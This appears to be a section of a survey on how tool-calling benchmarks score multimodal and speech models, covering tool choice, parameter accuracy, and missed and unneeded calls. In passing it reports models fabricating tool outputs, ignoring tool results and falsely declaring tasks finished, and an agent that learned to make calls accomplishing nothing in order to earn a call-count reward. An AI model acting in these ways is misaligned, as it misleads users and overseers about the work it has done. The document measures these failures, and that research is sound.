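| Exact match | The needed tools in a valid order, and nothing else | Timer, hose and sprinkler to water a lawn automatically |
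| Extra only | All the needed tools in a valid order, plus others | A conveyor and a scissor lift as well as the hand truck needed to move boxes |
| Missing only | Some of the needed tools and no wrong ones | A plow alone, for a field that also needs fertilizing and further tilling |
| Substitute | A wrong tool in place of a needed one | Wire cutters and pliers but no flux pen, for the circuit board |
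| Out of order | The right tools in an invalid order | Sanding a picture frame before gluing it |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best planner, with a set-F1 of 67.3%, but it got an exact match on only 21.0% of the scenes. Exact match requires a valid order as well as the right set. The one human annotator's exact-match rate was 38% overall and 75% on jobs in very familiar fields.

Some models ranked differently depending on the measure. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking beat GPT-4o on exact match, 9.3% to 5.6%. But when Ma and colleagues also accepted plans with extra tools, GPT-4o led 23.0% to 18.2%.

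Substitution was the most common type of failure for all seven models in the breakdown, but the label doesn't explain the cause. If the flux pen is missing from a plan, the model may not have seen it, or may have seen it without realizing that the repair required it. An ordinary tool-choice score is the same in both cases because it is based only on the plan. The recognition task helps distinguish them. If the model listed the flux pen there but left it out of the plan, the failure was one of choice.

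Ma and colleagues examined 100 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. Of the tools it missed, 22% were hidden or too small to recognize. It correctly identified another 41.3% in the recognition task but left them out of the plan. The remaining 36.7% were in plain view, but Gemini didn't name them in either task. Of the tools it wrongly included, 40% were not in the image, an error similar to inventing a tool name.

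Ma and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is knowing what tools are for, and that perception is rarely the problem. Their figures support this only in part. The 41.3% are clear failures of choice, but the other 58.7% are tools that Gemini never named, and most of those were in plain view. They also note that Grounding DINO, an object detector, found 70.5% of the tools, compared with about 57% for Gemini. But the detector had an easier task because it received the names of the tools to look for, and another of the models, Qwen3-VL-Plus, found 65.4% without the names.

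Evaluators could use the same two-task design for digital tools. In the Swiss bill example, a model that fails to identify the currency will skip WebSearch, and so will one that identifies the francs but does not convert them, so both get a set-F1 of 0.80. Asking each model separately which currency the bill is in would show which one misread the photograph.

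## Parameter accuracy: whether the call was filled in correctly

A call can name the right tool and still fail because the model filled in its parameters incorrectly. Parameter accuracy measures this, but papers use the term for at least four different scores, and the same call can do well on one and get zero on another.

### Four scores under one name

Suppose the user with the Swiss bill wants the tip of 6.00 francs converted to dollars at the rate for 20 November 2026. The model now has a ConvertCurrency tool with four required parameters. These are the parameters in the reference call and in the model's call:

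```
Reference: {"amount": 6.00, "from": "CHF", "to": "USD", "date": "2026-11-20"}
Model:     {"amount": "6.00", "from": "CHF", "to": "EUR", "day": "2026-11-20"}
```

The model wrote the amount as text instead of a number, specified euros instead of dollars, and used the parameter name "day" instead of "date".

| Score | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Reference parameters that appear in the call under the right name | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
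| Types | Reference parameters that appear with the type the schema requires | 2 of 4 (0.50) |
| Values | Reference parameters that appear with exactly the right value | 1 of 4 (0.25) |
| Whole call | Calls in which every parameter is correct | 0 of 1 (0.00) |

The argname-F1 score in m&m's covers only argument names. *AgroTools* (2026), a benchmark of farming tasks with images, uses a single score that requires parameters to be both valid and consistent with the reference call. GTA also reports a parameter score for individual steps.

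The whole-call score gets stricter as tools get more parameters. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each value right and errors are independent, it will get all four values in a ConvertCurrency call right only 81% of the time. A benchmark whose tools have more parameters will therefore produce lower scores even if the model is just as accurate on each value.

Parameter accuracy, like format correctness, depends on the denominator. A model that names the right tool in five of ten required calls, and fills in four of those correctly, scores 80% when counted over calls to the right tool and 40% when counted over all required calls.

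### Matching tool, name and value together

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, score values in a way that also takes account of missing and extra parameters. Their text-only dataset has 17,540 tasks in 29 languages, built on 3,571 real online services. They break each call into triples of tool, parameter name and value, and a triple counts only if all three parts match the reference:

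precision = matching triples / triples in the model's calls

recall = matching triples / triples in the reference calls

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The model's ConvertCurrency call contains four triples, and only (ConvertCurrency, from, CHF) matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.25. If the model had left out "day", the call would have contained only three triples. Precision would have risen to 0.33 and F1 to 0.29, with recall still at 0.25. Leaving a parameter out therefore lowers F1 slightly less than misnaming it, although ConvertCurrency would reject both calls.

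If the model had called WebSearch instead, no triple could have matched, whatever the parameters were. A low triple score can therefore result from poor tool choice, so it needs to be read next to a tool-choice score. GPT-4o, the best of the 24 models that Zhang and Zhu tested, scored an F1 of 89.0% on tools and 81.6% on triples. Hammer2.1-7B, a small model built for tool calling, scored 64.4% and 32.8%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the requests and was one of three models that drafted the reference answers.

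The two models also made different kinds of parameter error. Wrong values made up 54% of GPT-4o's parameter errors, while missing parameters made up 64% of Hammer2.1-7B's.

Watt-tool-8B had the third-highest triple score, 74.3%, even though only 5.5% of its outputs passed the format check. Zhang and Zhu's format includes written reasoning before the call, and this model wrote only the call. Its low format score is therefore weak evidence of whether software could have run its calls.

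### When two values count as the same

A strict comparison rejects "6.00" as the amount because it is text, not a number. If the evaluator first converts text to numbers where the schema requires numbers, the value score for the ConvertCurrency call doubles to 0.50. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied this conversion to the calls of one speech model in its comparison. Every method of comparing values makes some mistakes, as these examples from the bill show.

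| Method | Can wrongly accept | Can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Very little, if the reference is right | "(21.50 + 18.50) * 0.15", which gives the same tip |
| Normalisation (removing differences of form) | "Bill.jpg" for "bill.jpg", on a system where capitals matter | "Swiss franc" for "CHF", if no rule links them |
| Numeric tolerance of 5% | A price of 22.50 for 21.50 | A crop that starts at pixel 11 instead of pixel 10 |
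| Text similarity | 27.50 for 21.50 in a longer expression | A good search query in different words |
| Overlap of image regions | A crop that cuts off the price | A generous crop that includes it |

According to Hu and colleagues, BFCL ignores parameter order, spacing and formatting when it compares calls, and it allows for default values. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spoken requests also known as FDB 3.0, instead gives an LLM judge, GPT-4o, a list of rules. The judge should treat "August 20" as equal to "2026-08-20" and "Vegas" as equal to "Las Vegas", and it should accept numbers within 5% of the reference.

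The 5% rule makes sense for a rent budget, but some of the benchmark's tools take an order number or the last four digits of a bank card. Taken literally, the rule would accept 4812 for 4821, which is a different card. GPT-4o may not apply the rule to identifiers, but the prompt makes no exception for them. When a value should come from an earlier result, such as the identifier of a flight the model has just found, the judge accepts any real value that could plausibly have come from an earlier call, so booking the wrong flight from the list could pass.

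Text similarity gives partial credit, which suits search queries and messages but not numbers. The expressions "(18.50 + 21.50) * 0.15" and "(18.50 + 27.50) * 0.15" agree in 21 of 22 characters, so a character-based measure would score them at about 95% even though they give different tips. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu et al., 2026) limits this problem by using similarity only for text values and requiring an exact match for everything else. Its similarity measure, AlignScore, estimates whether two texts are factually consistent. M³-Bench (Zhou et al.) uses similarity more broadly, to match whole calls.

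The most reliable approach is probably to write a separate rule for each value. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated phone calls. Its rules can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range or a particular text pattern. For example, an account number can be required to match exactly while an amount may vary. Writing these rules takes a lot of work, however. The benchmark has 2,249 checks on tool calls for 490 scenarios.

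### Crops and other image regions

Cropping tools take a region of the image as a parameter, usually as the coordinates of a box. Two people who mark the same price on a photograph will rarely choose exactly the same pixels, so evaluators measure how far the boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

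Suppose the reference box surrounds the line on the bill with the price 21.50. The box is 200 pixels wide and 40 high, an area of 8,000 pixels, and the price occupies the last 50 pixels on the right. One model crops only the left 150 pixels of the line. The overlap is 6,000 pixels and the combined area is 8,000, so IoU is 0.75. Another model makes a crop of 400 by 100 pixels that contains the whole line. The overlap is 8,000 pixels and the combined area is 40,000, so IoU is 0.20. With a pass mark of 0.5, only the first crop passes, even though it leaves out the price.

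The problem gets worse when the relevant detail is tiny, because a sensible crop with some margin around it would have a very low IoU. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses high-resolution photographs in which the evidence takes up less than 0.7% of the image on average. It therefore scores crops by intersection over area, which divides the overlap by the area of the reference box or the model's crop, whichever is smaller. A crop passes if it scores above 0.5.

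The generous crop now scores 1 on this measure. But the crop that cuts off the price also scores 1, because it lies entirely inside the reference box. So does a box covering the entire photograph, because it contains the reference box.

Reporting coverage and size separately avoids some of this. *CropVLM* (2025) compared a model's crops with human-drawn boxes on 4,370 images containing text. Recall and crop size together were a better guide than IoU to the answering model's performance. In the example, the small crop covers 75% of the reference box and the large one covers 100%. Reporting the crop's size would make it clear when a model had simply selected the whole photograph.

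Pass thresholds and denominators can also distort the results. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), the model chooses from a fixed set of regions, such as quarters and halves of the image. The strict score requires an IoU of 1, and the relaxed score requires at least 0.25. If the target is one quarter of the image, selecting the entire image gives an IoU of exactly 0.25 and passes the relaxed score, although the model has located nothing. Both scores cover only cases where the model asked for a crop.

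*SciEGQA* (2025), which tests whether models can find evidence in scientific documents, leaves unreadable boxes out of the average IoU but counts them as zero when calculating the share of boxes above a pass mark. If a model produced five boxes with an IoU of 0.8 and five unreadable outputs, its average IoU would be 0.8, but only 50% of its attempts would reach a pass mark of 0.5.

### Misread images that look like parameter errors

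Suppose the model reads the second dish on the bill as 27.50 instead of 21.50. It sends Calculator "(18.50 + 27.50) * 0.15" and gets back 6.90 instead of 6.00. The call parses and runs, the tool is right, and the parameter has the right name and type. The value score records an error because the model misread the photograph, even though it understood the request and knew how to use the calculator.

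The run in which the model taxed the drink gets the same score, although better vision might not have prevented that mistake. The cause of a wrong value is clearer in text-only benchmarks, because the values are usually written out in the request. With a photograph, the model has to extract them before it can write the call.

Some benchmarks try to separate the causes by sorting failures into categories. *TOBench* used human annotators to sort them, with separate categories for parameter errors and failures of multimodal understanding. Once models had reached the right kind of tool, their failures often involved perception, such as extracting small visual details or locating a moment in time. *EgoBench* classes invalid parameters as structural faults and misread video as a perception fault. However, the misread 27.50 could reasonably go in either TOBench category, because an annotator who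 compared only the two calls would see a wrong parameter and would have to check the photograph to find the misreading.

Coordinates raise the same difficulty. *VTC-Bench* describes models that applied image tools based on a faulty impression of the image, without first extracting accurate coordinates. This is partly a perception error and partly a planning error, because the models could have used a tool to get the coordinates.

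The number of images may also matter. In MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues found that models scored roughly 20 points lower when all the images came at the start than when they arrived during the conversation. They identify memory across several images as a major bottleneck. A model with this problem could read every price correctly and still fill in the call with one from the wrong photograph.

### The same request, typed and spoken

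A more direct way to isolate perception is to give a model the same task in two forms, one of which requires no perception. This is easy with speech because a request can be typed or spoken without changing the correct call.

Laskar and colleagues used this method on two text benchmarks. One was Confetti, from which they took 313 requests that require a tool call. They converted the requests to speech using six combinations of speech generator and voice, and kept the original tool descriptions and reference calls. In a check of 300 clips, human listeners found that 97.7% of the clean recordings and 94.3% of the noisy ones preserved the content of the request.

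They then compared three settings. In the first, the model read the original text. In the second, it heard the recording directly. In the third, a speech pipeline transcribed the recording and passed the transcript to a text model. The table gives percent accuracy on Confetti, with tool names and parameter values scored together.

| Model | Original text | Direct speech | Speech pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
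| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Direct speech lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.8 points, and the pipeline lowered them by 1.7 to 5.2. Neither approach was consistently better. These losses are small compared with the gap between any of the scores and 100%, so most of the failures on Confetti were unrelated to speech input. However, the models received only the user's last message as speech, with the earlier conversation as text. Laskar and colleagues also consider generated speech easier than real calls.

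Vague wording lowered accuracy more than speech did. Laskar and colleagues rewrote the typed requests so that, for example, "San Diego Airport" became "this airport", and the model had to find the value earlier in the conversation. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 37.6%.

When a model handled a request perfectly as text but got it wrong as speech, the most common error was a wrong parameter value. This accounted for 57% of these failures for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. Wrong decisions about whether to use a tool came second, at 26–37%, and choosing the wrong tool accounted for 6–16%.

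Speech may not have caused all of these failures. Qwen3-Omni had 329 of them in 1,878 spoken attempts, or about 18%, yet its overall score fell by only 1.8 points. Other requests must have gone better when spoken, or the failed calls must have earned partial credit. The models' outputs also vary somewhat from run to run. Running the typed requests twice would show how many failures appear even when the input stays the same.

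### Voice agents and real recordings

FDB 3.0 uses 100 recordings of real people, who hesitate and correct themselves. An LLM judge gives one verdict per call, so parameter accuracy scores whole calls rather than individual parameters. A task passes only if the model calls exactly the expected tools and every call has correct parameters. The first three rows of this table come from *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open speech model. The GPT-Realtime scores come from Lin and colleagues, and the Gemini-3.5 Flash scores come from Hu and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

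| Model | Tool choice | Parameter accuracy | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat | 82.5 | 42.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 78.6 | 59.3 | 49.0 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-Realtime | 87.6 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini-3.5 Flash | 97.0 | 72.5 | 65.0 |

NemotronLabs VoiceChat appears to choose tools slightly better than both Gemini Live models, but its parameter accuracy is about 17 points lower and it passes far fewer tasks. Gemini-3.5 Flash almost always chooses the right tools but is less accurate with parameters. Its result isn't fully comparable with the others, because it received each request as a complete turn and could not act before the user had finished. Small differences between papers also mean little, since GPT-Realtime's parameter accuracy was 71.6% instead of 68.0% when Hu and colleagues tested it again.

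Lin and colleagues describe two tasks in which systems filled in a parameter incorrectly for different reasons. In one, a user clearly asked to convert 1,000 dollars to euros. The model Ultravox chose the right tool but converted the money to Nigerian naira, because it either misheard or reasoned badly. In the other, a user asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed this to Milan on 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome because it made the call more than two seconds before the user had finished speaking. A speech pipeline also searched for Rome, but because its transcription program had finalized the first version of the request before the correction arrived.

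Better transcription can improve calls without any change to the model that writes them. On a spoken version of BFCL, Hu and colleagues kept the same Qwen3 model and replaced only the speech recogniser. Accuracy on requests that require both several calls and a choice of tools rose from 55.1% to 61.1%, but the average across all request types rose by only 1.6 points.

Models can also get parameters wrong when they don't have to interpret audio. In MTVA-Bench, Mishra and colleagues tested the language model inside a voice agent by giving it the caller's words as text. Six of the seven models earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points for calling the right tools. The range was wider for parameter values, from 64.9% to 78.1%, and wider still for doing what the caller asked, from 42.4% to 73.3%.

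Mishra and colleagues conclude that tool choice is not what separates these models. Their figures support this, but parameter values explain only part of the 24.4-point spread in overall scores, because half of each overall score depends on the quality of the conversation. Three of the models scored within half a point of each other on the tasks but about 18 points apart on conversation. Only 53 of the 490 scenarios contained garbled or split messages, so most of the wrong values probably came from conversations the models received as clean text.

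## Missed calls and unneeded calls

Evaluators usually average format correctness and parameter accuracy over the calls a model makes. A missed call leaves nothing to parse and no parameters to compare, so it drops out of both averages and can even raise them. If a model reads sharp photographs of bills with ReadText but guesses the total on blurred ones, it avoids the calls that were most likely to go wrong, and its parameter accuracy goes up. To catch missed calls, an evaluator has to check for each task whether it needed a tool and whether the model called one.

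### Four possible outcomes

The answers to those two questions sort every task into one of four groups. The letters stand for the number of tasks in each.

| | Model called a tool | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|
| Task needed a tool | Needed call (a) | Missed call (b) |
| Task needed no tool | Unneeded call (c) | Correctly made no call (d) |

Three rates follow from the table:

missed-call rate = b / (a + b)

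unneeded-call rate = c / (c + d)

call rate = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 60 need a tool. Model A calls a tool on 45 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40. Model B calls a tool on 55 of the 60 and on none of the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 55% | 55% |
| Missed-call rate | 25% | 8.3% |
| Unneeded-call rate | 25% | 0% |
| Precision | 0.82 | 1.00 |
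| Recall | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The two models have the same call rate, although A misses three times as many needed calls. Recall, counted here by task, is 1 minus the missed-call rate. Precision depends on the mix of tasks as well as the unneeded-call rate. If the benchmark had 400 tasks that needed no tool instead of 40, and A's unneeded-call rate stayed at 25%, its precision would fall from 0.82 to 0.31.

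Accuracy on the decision to call, (a + d) divided by all tasks, has a similar weakness. On a benchmark where 90% of tasks need a tool, a model that always calls one scores 90%.

The table doesn't show which tool the model called. In the restaurant bill task, a web search for tipping advice counts as a needed call, so the mistake has to be measured by tool-choice accuracy. The table also doesn't show extra calls within a task that needs tools, since each task counts once.

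### Deciding whether a tool was needed

Calculating the rates of missed and unneeded calls requires deciding whether each task needs a tool. Benchmarks do this by annotating tasks, by designing them to need a tool or not, or by testing the model without tools. The choice of method can change the rates a great deal.

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) relied on human annotation. Its benchmark, VisualToolBench (formerly IRIS), has 1,204 tasks with images that a model should have to crop, rotate or enhance to find the answer. Contributors wrote the tasks, and reviewers discarded those that did not require working on the image. Annotation suits realistic tasks, but it records what a person thinks a model needs. A reviewer who has to zoom in to read a label may assume that a model must too.

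A designer can instead build tasks that no model could solve unaided. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, did this for part of When2Tool, a text-only benchmark with 2,700 test tasks. One task is to find the coolant class of "Taskforce Nimbus-73", which exists only in the benchmark's document collection, so a model that answers without searching must be guessing.

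Tasks that need no tool are harder to design. When2Tool has easy, medium and hard tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures such as tracing code. The easy ones include adding 20 and 20 and naming the capital of France. Sun and colleagues checked the difficulty levels by running six models without tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five of these models solved.

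| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 48.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 58.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7 | 63.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 69.1 | 21.3 |

Qwen3-1.7B failed almost two thirds of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B failed about one in six. If both models called a tool on every easy task, a benchmark that counts all such calls as unneeded would give both an unneeded-call rate of 100%, even though most of the smaller model's calls would probably be worth making.

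Testing each model without tools accounts for differences in what models can do unaided. Sun and colleagues did this in a later experiment, labeling a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. The labels then depend on the model as well as the task, so two models' missed-call rates no longer cover the same tasks. A stronger model may need a tool for fewer tasks, and those will be the hardest ones.

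Some When2Tool questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether 104729 is prime, so a model can guess correctly without a tool, and the method then wrongly labels the task as not needing one. Several attempts per task would reduce this error. The method also labels a task as needing a tool when the model fails both with and without one, even though the tool didn't help. To find out whether a call would have been useful, an evaluator has to compare the model's success rates with and without tools.

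Whether a multimodal model needs a tool can also depend on the image. A model may read a sharp photograph of the restaurant bill unaided but need ReadText or CropImage for a smaller copy. An annotation saying that the sharp photograph requires no tool would then be wrong for the smaller copy, even though the question is the same.

### Prompts that discourage calls

The models that Sun and colleagues tested called tools freely when the prompt gave no guidance on when to use them. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, almost two per task. Unneeded calls cost money and take time, so developers have a reason to discourage them.

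One prompt told the models to use tools sparingly because they were expensive. Qwen3-14B's calls fell from 2,211 to 1,020 across 2,250 tasks, but its accuracy also fell, from 93.7% to 77.3%. The prompt had removed needed calls along with unneeded ones. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 points on hard ones, although the models dropped fewer calls on the hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, as it made about a fifth fewer calls and its accuracy rose by a point.

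Prompting the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked better for the Qwen models but very badly for the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B's output described a planned tool call but never included a valid one. Its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations before it started writing, whether it would fail the task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. When they used its prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", tool calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

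The result supports the claim that the activations contain information about whether a tool is needed, which is weaker than their conclusion that models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. The classifier may be detecting signs of difficulty, such as very large numbers or unfamiliar names, that the model doesn't use when it decides whether to call a tool.

### ToolFailBench: 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't

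*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures missed and unneeded calls on text-only tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has nine tools, 150 required tasks and 50 control tasks. Required tasks ask for a specific value, such as a company's current share price, and control tasks ask about general concepts, such as how an investment method works.

The tools are simulated, and on required tasks they return values that differ from those a model may have learned in training. For example, a tool might report a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. An answer near $180 then shows that the model did not use the tool's result. After any call, the model must write its final answer without further calls.

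Soni reports six metrics. The first four add up to 100%, because every required task gets exactly one of those labels.

| Metric | Tasks | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-skip rate | Required | Made no valid call that ran |
| Clean tool-use rate | Required | Called the expected tool and used its result |
| Result-ignore rate | Required | Called the tool but did not use its result |
| Output-fabrication rate | Required | Called the tool but added invented details |
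| Unnecessary-tool-use rate | Control | Called a tool |
| Control accuracy | Control | Made no call and answered correctly |

A fixed set of rules and two LLM judges each label every response, and the majority label is final. This table gives the results for seven of the 19 models, in percent.

| Model | Tool skip | Clean use | Result ignored | Fabricated | Unneeded call | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
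| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 86.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 97.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 79.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2 | 79.1 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 65.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2 | 62.6 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 47.3 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

Tool skipping was the most common failure on required tasks for 18 of the 19 models. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, more often called the tool and then ignored the result. Unneeded calls were rare except in the two Llama models, which called tools on most control tasks. A correct answer that follows an unneeded call still counts as a failure, so these models' low control accuracy doesn't mean that they gave wrong answers.

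Soni argues that similar overall scores can hide different failures. The best evidence is that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored within 3 points of each other on clean tool use, but one made unneeded calls on 78% of control tasks and the other on none. Soni gives more attention to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose control accuracy differs by 89 points. That comparison shows that model size doesn't explain the unneeded calls, but it is weaker evidence for Soni's argument because the two models' clean-use scores were 16 points apart.

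The near-zero rates of unneeded calls are probably largely due to the prompt. Under the finance prompt, the model should answer directly when a question takes a form such as "explain X" or "what is X", and call a tool when the user wants a specific value. Most models could follow that rule. When2Tool's neutral prompt had no such rule, and its models called tools even for simple sums. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and most of their models, so the prompt may not be the only reason.

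The tool-skip rate also covers more than missed calls. It includes refusals and calls that the model wrote as ordinary text, which never ran. The two judges were also told to record a skip when the model called a tool other than the expected one. This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B "skipped" the tool on 21% of the tasks that needed one, even though it called a tool on 98% of the tasks that didn't. Many of those skips were probably calls to the wrong tool.

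Two further models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no call that ran on any task requiring a tool, and Soni left them out of the main ranking. Some of their answers named a tool and gave plausible values, as if the models had used it. The parser may have failed to recognise real attempts by mistral-7b. Evaluators therefore need to read some of the raw output before concluding that a model did not attempt a call.

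### When the only tool is web search

Choosing among several tools complicates these comparisons, and a benchmark can avoid the problem by offering only one. *MFCL Vision* (2025) has 250 questions about images of places, events, media, sports and shopping, with web search as the only tool. The model decides whether to search and, if so, what to search for.

The reference answers come from the web, and an automatic grader accepts only exact matches. Leading models' failures include visual reasoning errors, assumption bias, poor keyword selection and tool avoidance. Tool avoidance is a missed call, while a bad choice of keywords is a parameter error. Both score zero when the answer is wrong, so the exact-match score can't distinguish them. A model that skips the search but answers correctly from memory gets full credit.

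*MFCL Vision* also tests whether models cope with images that have been cropped, resized or stripped of a colour channel, such as red. If the question and the correct answer stay the same, a drop in accuracy must come from the change to the image. The change might lead a model to misidentify a building and search for the wrong name, or to answer from a misreading of the image without searching. Reporting how often each model searched before and after the change would help distinguish these two errors.

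### Proactivity, call success and call volume

VisualToolBench offers six tools: one that runs image-processing code, a general code interpreter, a calculator, web search, a web-page reader and a source of historical weather data. The questions don't mention which tool to use. Guo and colleagues describe each model's behaviour with three measures:

- **Proactivity** is the share of tasks on which the model calls at least one tool.
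- **Call success** is the share of calls that fit the schema and return a result that isn't empty.
- **Call volume** is the average number of calls per task.

Proactivity is the call rate, the share of tasks in which the model calls at least one tool. Reviewers kept only tasks that they thought needed work on the image, so subtracting proactivity from 100% gives a missed-call rate based on their judgment. The true rate may be higher, because a task with a single calculator call isn't counted as missed, even if the model never enlarges the image.

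According to Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* leaderboard, GPT-5-think called a tool on 99.5% of tasks, and 86.6% of its calls succeeded. Some other models called tools on fewer than 20% of tasks. Yet GPT-5-think passed only 18.7% of the tasks, the best result when the benchmark came out in October 2025. To pass, an answer must meet every criterion the task's author marked as critical. Visual perception errors accounted for 72% of the failures of GPT-5, a closely related model, so frequent use of the image tool didn't ensure that it read images correctly.

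Models that called tools on more tasks tended to pass more of them, and Guo and colleagues describe proactive tool use as a key driver of success. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI's models ranked highest on both measures and may have been better at the tasks anyway. Removing the tools is a more direct test. GPT-5's pass rate fell by about 11–14% when it lost its tools or received a weaker system prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 2.7% without tools.

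Gemini's result also casts doubt on the reviewers' judgment that the tasks required tools, since Gemini solved some of them without tools and did slightly better that way. For Gemini, some of the calls the benchmark treats as missed would not have been needed. The selection of tasks may also have affected the comparison, because Guo and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed it.

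Call volume is harder to interpret than proactivity. Scale Labs reports 16,116 calls for o3 and 10,212 for GPT-5, while the original paper reports 6,004 and 3,805. The ratio is about 1.6 to 1 in both, but the totals are not comparable. GPT-5 also passed more tasks than o3 with fewer calls, partly because it often combined several image operations in one call.

Scores have risen considerably since then. Scale Labs now ranks Muse Spark 1.1 first with a pass rate of 44.8%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 29.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 27.5%. GPT-5-think has dropped to sixth. The ranking is based only on pass rates, so we can't tell from it whether the newer models miss fewer calls or just interpret images more accurately.

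### Tools that models leave unused

On a computer desktop, a model can often finish a task without calling a tool. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look at screenshots and can either click and type or call a tool that does the work directly. To turn a heading red, for instance, an agent could select the text and open a menu, or make one tool call. The benchmark, OSWorld-MCP, has 309 tasks in office programs, a code editor, a web browser and other software.

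Fan and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a version of the same 8-billion-parameter multimodal model that does not. Listed tools could have helped on 230 of the 309 tasks. The Thinking model called a listed tool on 55 of those tasks (23.9%), and the Instruct model did so on 32 (13.9%).

The 76% and 86% figures are not rates of missed needed calls, because a tool that could help is not always necessary, and a model that finishes the task by clicking has not failed. Fan and colleagues therefore use the term "adoption gap". But clicking was not a reliable substitute, since the Thinking model completed only 30.5% of all tasks without tools.

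The next table shows how often each model called a tool in five kinds of software, and how its accuracy changed when tools became available. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are averages of five runs.

| Software | Thinking: tasks with a call | Thinking: accuracy | Instruct: tasks with a call | Instruct: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 52 | 51.3 → 45.2 | 22 | 29.9 → 14.8 |
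| Slides | 40 | 28.5 → 26.8 | 40 | 18.5 → 15.3 |
| Spreadsheets | 21 | 17.9 → 18.3 | 0 | 17.0 → 7.2 |
| Code editor | 14 | 57.1 → 68.6 | 19 | 49.5 → 38.1 |
| VLC media player | 0 | 24.7 → 40.0 | 0 | 27.1 → 16.5 |
| All 309 tasks | 17.8 | 30.5 → 34.5 | 10.4 | 25.4 → 19.5 |

Overall, access to tools raised the Thinking model's score by 4.0 points and lowered the Instruct model's by 5.9. Fan and colleagues link the difference to how the models decide whether to call a tool. The Instruct model never called the spreadsheet tools, sometimes invented tool names, and more often declared a task finished when it wasn't.

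The Thinking model did worse with tools in documents and slides, where it called them most. Its largest gain in the table was in VLC, where 16 of the 17 tasks had a useful tool but it never called one, so tool calls cannot explain that gain. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and normal variation between runs, so part of the overall 4-point improvement probably has the same causes.

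Another experiment tested whether the models would do better if they called tools more often. During training, an agent was rewarded for each new call that ran successfully and could change something, whether or not the task succeeded. Its use of spreadsheet tools on the training tasks rose from 3% to 33% after 23 steps, but its accuracy on 48 tasks it had not trained on didn't improve.

At least 98% of the calls ran without an error, but many accomplished nothing. All 23 attempts at a pattern-based find-and-replace and all 16 file-format conversions failed to do what the task required. The software reported success even when a search pattern matched no text. Fan and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the agent had learned to make calls it used to skip without learning to fill in their parameters, so a lower missed-call rate would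 have been a misleading sign of progress.

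## Matching calls to a reference in multi-step tasks

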